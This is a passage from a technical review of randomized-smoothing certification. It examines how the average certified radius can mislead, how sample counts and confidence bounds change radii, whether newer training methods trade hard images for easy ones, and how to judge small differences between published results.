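Sample counts differ between papers mainly because certification takes so much computing time. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each at over 1,500 hours on a graphics card. Large language models are slower still, and the intrusion detection study used 200 copies. Changing the sample count N changes every radius and can change which of two models ranks higher.

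Sun and colleagues show that changing the sample count N can change which classifier has the higher ACR. Their example has two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, and compares a constant classifier with one whose p_A is 0.9 on every image. The constant classifier has the higher ACR at N = 50, the lower one at N = 100 and the higher one again at N = 200.

Their calculation assumes that exactly 90% of the copies get the correct label, a shortcut that Cohen and colleagues also used to project results to other sample counts. In a real run, this share varies from image to image. A share above 90% lengthens the radius more than an equally large shortfall shortens it, so the average radius is slightly higher than calculated. The last column below accounts for this.

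| N | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9, exactly 90% of votes | p_A = 0.9, votes vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.915 |
| 250 | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.953 |
| 100,000 | 1.906 | 1.265 | 1.265 |

With varying votes, the second reversal comes a little after N = 200 instead of before it. The ranking still changes twice.

The constant classifier certifies half the images, so it leads whenever the ceiling is more than twice the other classifier's radius. Between 50 and 200 copies, the ratio of the ceiling to that radius stays close to 2, so small differences in how they grow can change the order. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead because the ceiling keeps rising, while the radius at p_A = 0.9 can never exceed 1.28, however many copies CERTIFY uses.

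Sun and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the constant classifier should count as more robust. The certified accuracy curves at N = 100,000 show the choice more clearly than the averages. The classifier with p_A = 0.9 certifies every image up to a radius of 1.26 and none beyond, while the constant classifier certifies half of them up to 3.81. Against any attack smaller than 1.26, the first classifier certifies twice as many images. The constant classifier has the higher ACR because of larger radii that may not matter to anyone.

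### Does the average shrink by a common ratio?

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reaches a conclusion that seems to rule out such reversals. According to its Theorem 5.3, using N copies instead of infinitely many multiplies the ACR by about

1 − 1.64 z/√N,

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The factor doesn't depend on the model. If it held exactly, every ACR in a table would shrink in the same proportion when N falls, and the order would never change.

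For a single image, the lower bound on p_A lies about z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/N) below p_A. Multiplying this gap by the slope of the radius formula gives the loss in radius, and dividing by the full radius gives the fraction lost, which is z/√N times a quantity that depends only on p_A. The paper treats this quantity as constant, at 1.64, for all p_A above 0.7. Every image then loses the same fraction of its radius, so the average radius shrinks by that fraction too.

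The result assumes that nearly all images have a p_A above 0.7 and that no p_A equals exactly 0 or 1. According to a footnote, the second assumption holds in practice because only a classifier that is constant everywhere could produce such a p_A. Sun and colleagues' example uses such a classifier, so the two results don't contradict each other. An earlier version, *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024), also assumed that p_A was spread evenly over an interval ending at 1, which the newer proof doesn't require.

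However, the quantity is not very constant. By the paper's own expression it is about 1.3 at p_A = 0.9, 1.6 at 0.99, 2.8 at 0.999 and 5.5 at 0.9999. Near 1 it grows without limit, for the same reason that the radius formula becomes so steep there. The effect on actual certificates is milder but still visible. These are the radii in units of σ when the share of correct votes equals p_A:

| p_A | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000 | Share of radius kept |
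|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 2.29 | 1.98 | 86% |
| 0.999 | 3.00 | 2.36 | 79% |
| 1 | 3.81 | 2.46 | 65% |

The theorem predicts 84% for every row, which is close in the middle of the table and too high at both ends. An image with a p_A of 0.99999 behaves much like the last row, where p_A is exactly 1, because 1,000 copies will nearly always produce a unanimous vote.

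The prediction is close to the results of the paper's main experiment, which adds noise to the image in a prompt to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. A second model judges whether each response is harmful. With 100 noisy copies, the average radius is roughly 60% of its value at 1,000 copies and about half its value at 10,000. The formula gives 55% and 49%.

It works less well for the CIFAR-10 classifiers in Sun and colleagues' table. Images with a p_A below one half cause no error, since they count as zero at any N. But at σ = 0.5, about 11% of the images under Gaussian training have a p_A between 0.5 and 0.7, and the newer methods push many images towards the ceiling. A rough conversion of the printed curves from N = 100,000 to N = 1,000 leaves Gaussian training with 81% of its ACR, CAT-RS with 73% and the method of Sun and colleagues with 72%. The method of Sun and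 colleagues leads CAT-RS by 0.760 to 0.757 in the published table, but at N = 1,000 it would trail by about 0.550 to 0.555. Its lead over Gaussian training would shrink by about half.

So the common ratio is a reasonable guide to how much an ACR will fall, and methods with very different ACRs stay in the same order. But methods whose ACRs differ by a percent or less may switch order, and the leading methods are often that close.

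For certified accuracy at a fixed radius, using fewer copies raises the p_A an image needs, and the new requirement is the same for every model. Two models therefore rank as they previously did at a somewhat larger radius, so their order changes only if their curves cross between the two radii. The shift is slight at small radii. In the intrusion detection study, going from 200 to 1,000 copies changed certified accuracy at radius 0.05 by at most 4.1 percentage points, and by at most 1.2 in five of six cases. The better of the two language models stayed the same on every dataset.

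Suppose two models use the same σ and, for every threshold from one half upwards, one model has a larger share of images with p_A at or above it. That model's expected ACR and certified accuracy are then at least as high as the other's at every N. Gaussian training and the constant classifier don't meet this condition on CIFAR-10, and neither do most pairs of methods in the table.

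## Testing whether training methods gained only on easy inputs

The constant classifier shows what the ACR can reward in principle. Sun and colleagues argue that the ACR has also influenced published training methods. They say newer methods raise the ACR by improving on easy inputs at the expense of hard ones, and that a method designed to do this can match them.

### Who claimed the lead, and on what grounds

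Their literature survey covers ICML, ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS, starting in 2020 because papers first reported the ACR that year. It includes only papers that certify with CERTIFY and propose a general-purpose method. Thirteen papers qualify, ten of which claim the best results with a customized base classifier. Of the eight that report the ACR, only one improves certified accuracy at every radius.

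Sun and colleagues go too far in concluding that these seven papers claim the lead "solely based on ACR", because researchers can also cite large radii or lower computation. Jeong and Shin (2020) emphasize in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* that their method, Consistency, needs much less training time, and one of their CIFAR-10 models trained 2.7 times faster than its rivals.

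The description fits SmoothMix better. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports beating Consistency on CIFAR-10 "by a significant margin", based on an increase in ACR from 0.720 to 0.737 at σ = 0.5. In the same table, SmoothMix has lower certified accuracy than Consistency at radii 0 (61.8% against 64.3%), 0.25 and 0.5, and higher certified accuracy from 0.75 on.

Two of the ten papers claim the lead without using the ACR, and both improve certified accuracy at every radius. We would expect this if the ACR makes it easier to claim a lead when curves cross. But authors whose curve is higher everywhere also have little need for an average, and ten papers are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

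The weakness was partly known before the critique. Jeong and colleagues explained in 2021 that correctly classifying a few more images with radii near zero adds little to the ACR, and that certified accuracy can complement the ACR. For example, at σ = 0.25, SmoothMix and Consistency have almost the same ACR, 0.553 and 0.552, while their accuracies at radius zero are 77.1% and 75.8%.

Reporting has been mixed since the critique. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which shares three authors with the critique, reports its gains at particular radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports certified accuracies but still claims a state-of-the-art ACR of 2.886 at σ = 1.0 on handwritten digits.

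### How the newer methods train

The evidence concerns four methods in particular, all of which extend Gaussian training:

- SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, alters each training image to make the smoothed classifier less confident in the correct label, then trains on noisy copies of the altered image.
- Consistency adds a penalty when the network's predictions on the noisy copies of an image differ from their average.
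- SmoothMix uses an attack with no fixed size limit to find an image that the classifier confidently puts in another class, then trains the network to become less certain along the first half of the path towards it.
- CAT-RS, which Jeong, Kim and Shin (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, introduced, usually ignores the hardest noisy copies of an image if the network mislabels some of them, and searches for more damaging noise if the network labels them all correctly.

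CAT-RS therefore treats easy and hard images differently by design. So does MACER, whose loss term for enlarging radii applies only to images that the classifier already gets right. Jeong, Kim and Shin argue that some images can't be recognized under every noise pattern, and that a network forced to label all their noisy copies correctly has to memorize the noise. They hope that relaxing this requirement in CAT-RS will protect accuracy on such images.

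### Fewer images in the middle

Sun and colleagues plot the distribution of p_A, the accuracy under noise, for each method on CIFAR-10. At all three noise levels, the newer methods have more test images with p_A near 0 and near 1 than Gaussian training does. Sun and colleagues also report that the newer methods have more images with p_A below one half on ImageNet.

Much of this is already visible in the certified accuracy table, because at a fixed σ every radius corresponds to a level of p_A. Subtracting neighbouring columns at σ = 0.5 gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images in each range:

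| Accuracy under noise p_A | Gaussian training (%) | Consistency (%) | CAT-RS (%) | Sun and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 40.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.84 | 23.0 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| 0.84 to 0.977 | 22.0 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.977 to 0.9987 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| above 0.9987 | 9.4 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 29.0 |

The boundaries are approximate, and the first row includes a few images just above one half on which CERTIFY abstains.

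Between Gaussian training and CAT-RS, the share of images with p_A from 0.5 to 0.977 falls from 45.0% to 23.8%. At least 640 of the 10,000 test images are easy for the Gaussian-trained network but hard for CAT-RS, with p_A dropping below 0.5. CAT-RS also raised p_A from below 0.977 to above it on at least 1,480 images, so it improved many images that Gaussian training had left with moderate margins. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' suggestion that the gains come only from images with a p_A already very close to 1.

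The plots also show differences among images with less than half of their noisy copies classified correctly, which certified accuracy doesn't distinguish. More images near zero means that the newer classifiers are more often wrong on nearly every noisy copy. Consistency could produce this effect directly, because its penalty doesn't depend on the correct label. A network that labels every noisy copy of a cat image "dog" minimizes that penalty, and only the ordinary classification loss penalizes the error. The practical harm is harder to judge, since images below one half get no certificate for the correct label anyway.

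Comparing two whole distributions also can't show whether a method sacrifices performance on hard images, because different images may be hard for each classifier. We would have to pick the images that are hard under Gaussian training and test the new method on those same images.

Sun and colleagues say in the official abstract that existing training strategies "consistently" reduce robustness on hard samples. On CIFAR-10, this holds against their own Gaussian baseline but not against the weaker Gaussian baseline in the CAT-RS paper, where MACER and SmoothMix are more accurate than the baseline at radius zero when σ = 0.25.

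CAT-RS on ImageNet is a more interesting exception. These are the results of Jeong, Kim and Shin at σ = 1.0, in percent:

| Radius r | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
| Consistency | 41 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 17 |
| SmoothMix | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| CAT-RS | 44 | 38 | 35 | 31 | 27 | 20 |

Consistency and SmoothMix lose three or four percentage points of certified accuracy at radius zero, while CAT-RS loses none and gains eight points at radius 2.0. The results come from 500 test images and are rounded to whole percentages, so CAT-RS could have a small loss that the table doesn't show. But nothing in the table suggests that it achieved large radii by losing accuracy on hard images.

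### How strongly each image pulls on the network

During training, each image's loss has a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the network's parameters that would reduce that loss fastest. Sun and colleagues use the average length of this gradient as a rough measure of an image's influence on the network. They measured it for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, separately for easy and hard images:

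| Method | Easy images | Hard images | Easy relative to hard | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

Under Gaussian training, a hard image affects the model more than twice as strongly as an easy one because its loss is larger. All four newer methods shift the balance towards easy images, but only CAT-RS gives them more weight than hard ones. SmoothAdv and SmoothMix weight the two groups about equally, and Consistency still gives hard images more weight. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that these methods "prioritize easy samples over hard samples" therefore holds for all four only relative to Gaussian training. The ratio of easy to hard weight doesn't track the ACR closely, since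 SmoothAdv has the second-highest ratio and the second-lowest ACR.

CAT-RS drops difficult noisy copies of hard images and adds difficult ones for easy images, so the ratio of 4.28 confirms that it works as intended. The ratio doesn't show that CAT-RS hurts performance on hard images. Of the newer methods in the ImageNet table, only CAT-RS keeps the accuracy of Gaussian training at radius zero.

### A method built to favour easy images

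Sun and colleagues then tested their explanation by experiment. If attention to easy images raises the ACR, Gaussian training should catch up with the newer methods once it, too, favours easy images. Their CIFAR-10 procedure has four steps:

1. Train normally, with four noisy copies per image, for a warm-up of 60 epochs (passes through the training set) out of 150. At σ = 0.5 the warm-up lasts 70 epochs.
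2. Estimate the p_A of every training image from 100 noisy copies and permanently drop those below a threshold, which is 0.5 at σ = 0.25 and 0.4 at the other two noise levels. This leaves 91%, 80% and 58% of the data at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The number of training steps stays the same, so the remaining images appear more often.
3. Every ten epochs, estimate each remaining image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies, and draw images with larger radii more often.
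4. Before training on a noisy copy, adjust its noise in a few small steps to make the network mislabel it, while keeping the length of the noise the same.

The preference in the third step is mild. Under the paper's formula, the network trains on an image with 16 correct copies about 1.64 times as often as one with 14 or fewer.

The fourth step addresses a shortage of useful examples by finding noisy copies that the network misclassifies. If an image has a p_A of 0.999, only one noisy copy in a thousand is misclassified. With four copies per epoch, training would include such a copy about once in 250 epochs, which is longer than the whole training run. Gaussian noise vectors of equal length are equally probable, so the adjusted noise is no less likely than the original. At σ = 0.5, the search can move the noise by at most 1.5, while the noise has a typical length of about 28.

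The resulting ACRs on CIFAR-10 are the highest in the comparison:

| Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.844 |

The first two leads over CAT-RS are small enough to be chance, but the third is clear.

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues simplified the procedure by skipping the weighted sampling and dropping hard images before training began. They identified the hard images using a network already trained with Gaussian noise. The simplified procedure recovered 94.6%, 96.5% and 85.2% of the ACR gains that earlier methods had made over Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. At σ = 1.0, earlier work had raised the ACR from 0.875 to 1.071, so recovering 85.2% of that gain gives an ACR of about 1.04.

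The experiment shows that a high ACR doesn't require training for robustness on all the data. It is weaker evidence about how earlier methods achieved their high ACR, partly because the noise search closely resembles a part of CAT-RS, which also moves each noise vector a short distance in the most damaging direction and then restores its mean and standard deviation, and so its length. Some of the progress the new method replicates therefore comes from a technique much like one already in use.

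The two methods also have different certified accuracy curves despite their nearly equal ACRs. At σ = 0.5, the new method is 3.0 points behind CAT-RS at radius zero and 2.4 points ahead at 1.75. At σ = 0.25, it beats CAT-RS at every printed radius, including radius zero (76.6% to 76.3%). Sun and colleagues also rank it above CAT-RS at that noise level by their stricter standard, which covers every level of p_A from one half upwards. So at σ = 0.25, a method designed to neglect hard images ends up with no more hard images than CAT-RS, its strongest rival.

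### Which step costs accuracy

Sun and colleagues also trained networks with every combination of the three changes: dropping hard images, weighted sampling and the noise search. The table shows accuracy at radius zero, in percent, and the ACR for six of the eight versions.

| Training | r = 0, σ = 0.25 | r = 0, σ = 0.5 | r = 0, σ = 1.0 | ACR, σ = 0.25 | ACR, σ = 0.5 | ACR, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
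| Gaussian training | 81.3 | 68.7 | 51.5 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |
| Dropping only | 81.2 | 68.4 | 46.8 | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.665 |
| Sampling only | 81.3 | 68.1 | 49.9 | 0.512 | 0.662 | 0.695 |
| Search only | 76.7 | 63.4 | 47.3 | 0.537 | 0.701 | 0.690 |
| Sampling and search | 75.0 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 0.554 | 0.741 | 0.818 |
| All three | 76.6 | 59.3 | 42.0 | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.844 |

The Gaussian figures at σ = 0.5 come from the paper's main comparison. Its ablation table instead uses the weaker Gaussian baseline mentioned earlier, with an ACR of 0.525, and that row is identical to the one in the CAT-RS paper. Compared with this baseline, dropping hard images raises certified accuracy at every radius that can be certified, including from 65.7% to 68.4% at radius zero. Compared with the stronger baseline, which used four noisy copies per image like the other versions, it lowers certified accuracy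 by 0.3 points at radius zero and raises it by 1.8 to 5.4 points at the other radii.

Removing the fifth of the training images that were hardest for the network barely lowered certified accuracy at radius zero and raised it at all other radii. The result at σ = 0.25 is similar. The losses were clear only at σ = 1.0, where 42% of the images were removed. Certified accuracy there fell by 4.7 points at radius zero and 2.0 points at radius 0.25, but rose at radii of 0.5 and above.

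The noise search alone lowers accuracy at radius zero by 4.6, 5.3 and 4.2 points at the three noise levels. Weighted sampling does little harm alone, but adding it to the search lowers accuracy by another 1.7, 7.3 and 7.6 points.

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that dropping hard images sacrifices them. When the other two changes are already in place, dropping hard images raises accuracy at radius zero by 1.6, 3.2 and 2.3 points. One possible explanation, based on the argument behind CAT-RS, is that images the network can't learn under heavy noise may force it to memorize, which interferes with learning the others. The search would make this worse by making the noisy copies of those images even harder. The ablation doesn't test this explanation. It also reports only totals, so accuracy may still have fallen on test images that resemble the dropped ones while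 a larger number of other images gained.

Further tests at σ = 0.5 support the same conclusion. Changing the threshold for dropping images left accuracy at radius zero between 59.2% and 60.0%. Extending the warm-up from 70 to 130 epochs raised accuracy at radius zero from 59.3% to 61.4% and lowered it at radius 1.75 from 23.0% to 19.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the hard images staying in training for longer. But a longer warm-up also delays the weighted sampling and the search, the more computationally intensive steps in their procedure, because both start when the warm-up ends.

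### Choosing settings by the ACR

The number of search steps has a much larger effect. These are the results at σ = 0.5 with everything else unchanged:

| Maximum search steps | ACR | r = 0 (%) | r = 0.5 (%) | r = 1.0 (%) | r = 1.75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.719 | 66.2 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 0.752 | 62.0 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 19.7 |
| 6 | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 0.748 | 57.0 | 48.0 | 38.7 | 23.6 |
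| 10 | 0.732 | 54.1 | 45.9 | 37.8 | 24.6 |

The main comparison uses six steps, which give the highest ACR. With two steps, the same method is 6.9 points more accurate at radius zero. This version trails Gaussian training by 2.5 points at radius zero but beats it at every radius from 0.25 up. It also beats Consistency, which has about the same ACR, at every reported radius up to 1.0. Someone who cares about small changes to the input would choose two steps, even though six give a higher ACR.

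Even when the training loss doesn't contain the ACR, researchers can end up favoring methods that do worse at small radii if they use the ACR to decide which version to publish or compare against. For each baseline, Jeong, Kim and Shin chose the configuration with the highest ACR at each σ. SmoothMix involves a similar choice. At σ = 0.5, its basic version has 65.0% accuracy at radius zero and an ACR of 0.715, slightly below that of Consistency. Training on images altered by one step of the attack lowers accuracy to 61.8% and raises the ACR to 0.737, which the paper's introduction presents as an improvement on the previous best.

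### Progress at large radii

Sun and colleagues accept that the field "has indeed made progress over the years". They note that existing methods, like theirs, increase certified accuracy at large radii, and they want researchers to re-evaluate these methods with better metrics instead of discarding them.

The progress also shows up without averaging. On the best-σ curves for CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 23.8% for Gaussian training and 38.5% for CAT-RS. At radius 2.0, the figures are 6.0% and 19.3%. CAT-RS also leads at radius 0.5, by 58.8% to 50.0%, so the gains aren't confined to large radii. Gaussian training is ahead only at radius zero.

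## Telling a real difference from noise and unequal conditions

Recent methods often differ by a percentage point or less in certified accuracy, or by a few thousandths in ACR. Gaps that small can come from the choice of test images or from luck in a single training run. Larger gaps can come from a poorly trained baseline or from differences in how the certificates were computed.

### How much the test images matter

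A test set is a sample of the images a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a certified accuracy p on n images, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so each image accounts for 0.2 percentage points of certified accuracy, and the standard error is 2.2 points when accuracy is near 50%. With the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error at that accuracy is 0.5 points. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so if a model scores 49% on 500 images, its true accuracy is probably between about 44.5% and 53.5%.

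The ACR has a standard error too, equal to the standard deviation of the radii divided by √n. At σ = 0.5, the published curves imply a standard deviation of about 0.8. That gives a standard error of about 0.036 for 500 images and 0.008 for 10,000.

If two methods were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 3.2 points for 500 images each and 0.7 for 10,000. But papers nearly always use the same images for both methods, and some images are hard for every network. A sample with many hard images lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when we compare the results image by image.

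Only images that exactly one of the two methods certifies affect the difference. If method A alone certifies b images and method B alone certifies c, A's lead is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose network A certifies 250 of 500 images and network B certifies 240. If 20 images are certified only by A and 10 only by B, A's lead is 2.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.1. If the networks disagree more often, with 55 images certified only by A and 45 only by B, the lead is the same but its standard error is 2.0.

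A simple test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time, so this lead is weak evidence. Even if every disagreement favours the same method, there must be at least six for that probability to fall below the customary 5%. On 500 images, a lead of less than 1.2 points therefore can't meet that threshold, however much the two sets of certified images overlap.

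### Small gaps on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues appear to have used a test set of 500 images for their ImageNet scores. Of the 14 nonzero certified accuracies for their own method, 13 are multiples of 0.2 percentage points. With a much larger test set, we would expect about seven. The exception, 55.5%, isn't possible with 500 images and may be a misprint.

If the test set did have 500 images, many of the gaps in the table amount to only a few images. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, Consistency has 44.0%, the method of Sun and colleagues 43.8% and SmoothMix 43.4%, so the highest and lowest differ by three images. SmoothMix has the highest ACR at that noise level, 0.846 against 0.842, but the standard error of each figure is about nine times the gap between them. The claim that the simplified method recovers 96.5% of earlier progress is also too precise, since a change of 0.01 in its ACR would move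 that percentage by about nine points.

The same caution applies to the losses at radius zero. At σ = 1.0, Consistency certifies 10 fewer images than Gaussian training, and SmoothMix certifies 20 fewer. SmoothMix's loss would be clearly distinguishable from noise only if it and Gaussian training disagreed on no more than about 100 images, and we can't tell from the printed totals how often they disagreed. The evidence for gains at large radii is stronger. At radius 2.0, CAT-RS certifies 37 more images than Gaussian training, which is 2.8 standard errors even if we ignore the pairing.

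### Repeating the training run

Retraining the same network with a different random seed also changes the result. Sun and colleagues trained their own method three times on CIFAR-10 but compared it with a single result for CAT-RS.

| σ | ACR in the main comparison | Mean and standard deviation of three runs | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.564 | 0.5613 ± 0.0022 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.7587 ± 0.0011 | 0.757 |
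| 1.0 | 0.844 | 0.8434 ± 0.0003 | 0.815 |

At σ = 0.25, the method's three-run mean ACR is slightly below that of CAT-RS, so its lead in the main comparison disappears. The main comparison also gives the method higher certified accuracy than CAT-RS at every radius, but at radius 0.75 the lead is only 48.3% to 48.2%, and the three-run mean is 48.15%. At the other radii, the mean is still ahead by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

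Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation. A 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side, or from 0.756 to 0.761 at σ = 0.5. The CAT-RS figure of 0.757 lies inside that interval, and its own error is unknown. At σ = 1.0, however, the lead is 0.028, which would remain clear even if CAT-RS varied ten times as much between runs as the method of Sun and colleagues.

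All three values in the main comparison are above the corresponding three-run mean. We would expect this if an author tried many settings and reported the best result, because the best result usually reflects some luck as well as good settings. In Sun and colleagues' tests at σ = 0.5, three neighbouring thresholds for dropping hard images gave ACRs of 0.760, 0.757 and 0.758, which are too close to show which threshold is best.

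Experiments by Zhai and colleagues suggest that MACER may vary more. They tried eight evenly spaced caps on the radius at σ = 0.5, and over the three highest the ACR fell from 0.712 to 0.634, then rose to 0.695. The cap itself is unlikely to have caused both changes. At that noise level, MACER has an ACR of 0.726, against 0.709 for the model by Salman and colleagues. This lead is much smaller than the changes between caps, so repeated runs are needed before anyone can rely on it.

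These standard deviations don't include the error from the choice of images, because every run used the same test set. A reliable comparison needs enough training runs and enough images, since adding more of one doesn't reduce the error from the other.

### Conflicting Gaussian baselines

Differences in the baseline can be much larger than either kind of random error. For Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues list an ACR of 0.416, using the network that Cohen and colleagues had released. Sun and colleagues list 0.486 for the same method, but they trained with four noisy copies of each image.

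Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) report a third figure in *Accelerated Smoothing*, where they certified a pretrained network of the kind Cohen and colleagues describe. The table also includes a version of MACER without its second loss term, which rewards larger radii. This version is close to Gaussian training with 16 noisy copies per image.

| Network at σ = 0.25 | r = 0 (%) | r = 0.25 (%) | r = 0.5 (%) | r = 0.75 (%) | ACR |
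|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, Zhai and colleagues | 75 | 60 | 43 | 26 | 0.416 |
| Gaussian, Bhardwaj and colleagues | not listed | 63.2 | 43.1 | 25.1 | 0.435 |
| Gaussian, Sun and colleagues | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0.486 |
| MACER without its second term | 82 | 67 | 51 | 32 | 0.488 |
| MACER, Zhai and colleagues | 81 | 71 | 59 | 43 | 0.556 |
| MACER, Sun and colleagues | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 0.529 |

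The third and fourth rows nearly agree, although they come from different papers. This suggests that using several noisy copies per image explains much of the conflict between the baselines. Longer training is a less likely explanation, because Zhai and colleagues trained MACER for 440 epochs, while Sun and colleagues trained their baseline for 150.

The choice of baseline reverses the result at radius zero. MACER beats Gaussian training by 81% to 75% in the first paper but loses by 78.7% to 81.3% in the second, and its lead in ACR shrinks from 0.140 to 0.043. Part of the change comes from MACER's lower scores in the second paper. A shorter training run might explain that drop, since Zhai and colleagues got an ACR of 0.531 when they trained MACER for only 150 epochs, close to the 0.529 that Sun and colleagues got.

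The older baseline's reported ACR also appears to be too low. At σ = 0.5, Zhai and colleagues list an ACR of 0.491 for Gaussian training, but joining their printed certified accuracies with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.521. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an ACR of 0.524 for a nearly identical curve. The baseline's true ACR was therefore probably about 0.52, which would reduce MACER's lead at that noise level from 0.235 to about 0.20.

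The CIFAR-10 results support the claim that newer methods sacrifice hard inputs. Every newer method loses at least 2.6 points of accuracy at radius zero against Sun and colleagues' Gaussian baseline. That is more than four standard errors, so the choice of test images doesn't explain the loss. Earlier papers could miss it because they compared their methods with a weaker baseline.

But a comparison between separately trained networks doesn't show that the new loss function caused the difference. For that, we need networks that differ only in the loss. Zhai and colleagues trained such a series by varying λ, the weight of MACER's second loss term. At σ = 0.5:

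| λ | r = 0 (%) | r = 0.5 (%) | r = 1.0 (%) | r = 1.5 (%) | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 44 | 21 | 6 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 70 | 53 | 36 | 18 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 66 | 53 | 37 | 19 | 0.726 |
| 8 | 62 | 50 | 37 | 21 | 0.700 |
| 16 | 60 | 51 | 36 | 21 | 0.711 |

With λ = 2, the ACR rises by more than a third and accuracy at radius zero rises by one point. With λ = 16, the ACR is about the same as with λ = 2, but accuracy at radius zero is ten points lower. These are single runs, so the one-point gain may be noise. Still, rewarding larger radii on images that the network already classifies correctly doesn't seem to require losing accuracy on hard ones. Accuracy at radius zero drops when the reward is too strong. The claim of Sun and colleagues is therefore fair for the networks they tested, but not for every way to train for larger radii.

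### Different radii from the same votes

Two papers can also get different radii from identical votes if one uses the full formula, which includes the runner-up's share, and the other uses the short formula in CERTIFY. Suppose that at σ = 0.5 an image gets 70% of its votes for the correct label and 10% for the runner-up. Ignoring sampling error, the short formula gives a radius of 0.26 and the full one 0.45. At radius 0.4, the image counts toward certified accuracy only under the full formula.

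A paper may compute its results with a different formula from the one in its background section. Zhai and colleagues define the certified radius with the full formula, but they compute their reported radii with Cohen and colleagues' code, which uses the short one. This makes their results comparable with other CERTIFY results.

The certified radius also depends on how p_A is bounded. One can count votes for a label, or average the probabilities that the network assigns to it and apply a bound suited to averages. Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods on nine CIFAR-10 models, and counting votes consistently gave larger radii.

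The choice of bound alone can change the ceiling radius. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81σ with the Clopper–Pearson bound in CERTIFY, 3.57σ with the empirical Bernstein bound that Zhai and colleagues used for averaged probabilities, and 2.52σ with the simpler Hoeffding bound. At σ = 0.5, a perfect classifier would therefore have a certified accuracy of zero at radius 1.5 under the Hoeffding bound and 100% under either of the others.

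Changing α has a smaller effect on the radii. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the maximum certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.91σ, but on 10,000 images it also raises the allowed average number of false certificates from 10 to 100. Changing the sample count N can distort a comparison more, and can even reverse a ranking, as in the constant classifier example.

### Correcting for false certificates

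The correction that Cohen and colleagues derived for false certificates is a lower bound on the share of images that the smoothed classifier really does label correctly and robustly. If the printed certified accuracy is s on n images, the bound is

(s − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/n) − ln(1/ρ)/(3n)) / (1 − α),

where ρ is the chance that the bound itself fails. The first term subtracted is the expected share of false certificates if every image could produce one. The next two allow for an unlucky run with more of them than expected.

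Take their headline result on ImageNet, 49% at radius 0.5 on 500 images, with α and ρ both 0.001:

(0.490 − 0.001 − 0.0053 − 0.0046) / 0.999 = 0.480.

The corrected score is 48.0%. The correction is almost the same for every method with the same n and α, so it can't change a ranking. It also doesn't account for the error from the choice of test images, which is much larger than the correction when there are 500 images.

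### Predicted radii

This correction relies on each certificate being false with probability at most α, which some faster methods don't guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict from the unaltered image how the base classifier's votes would split. They multiply the predicted shares by 100,000 and put the results into the usual formula as if they were real counts. They sample only 100 noisy copies, to check that the predicted top label is right. Certification takes about 18 milliseconds instead of 11.5 seconds.

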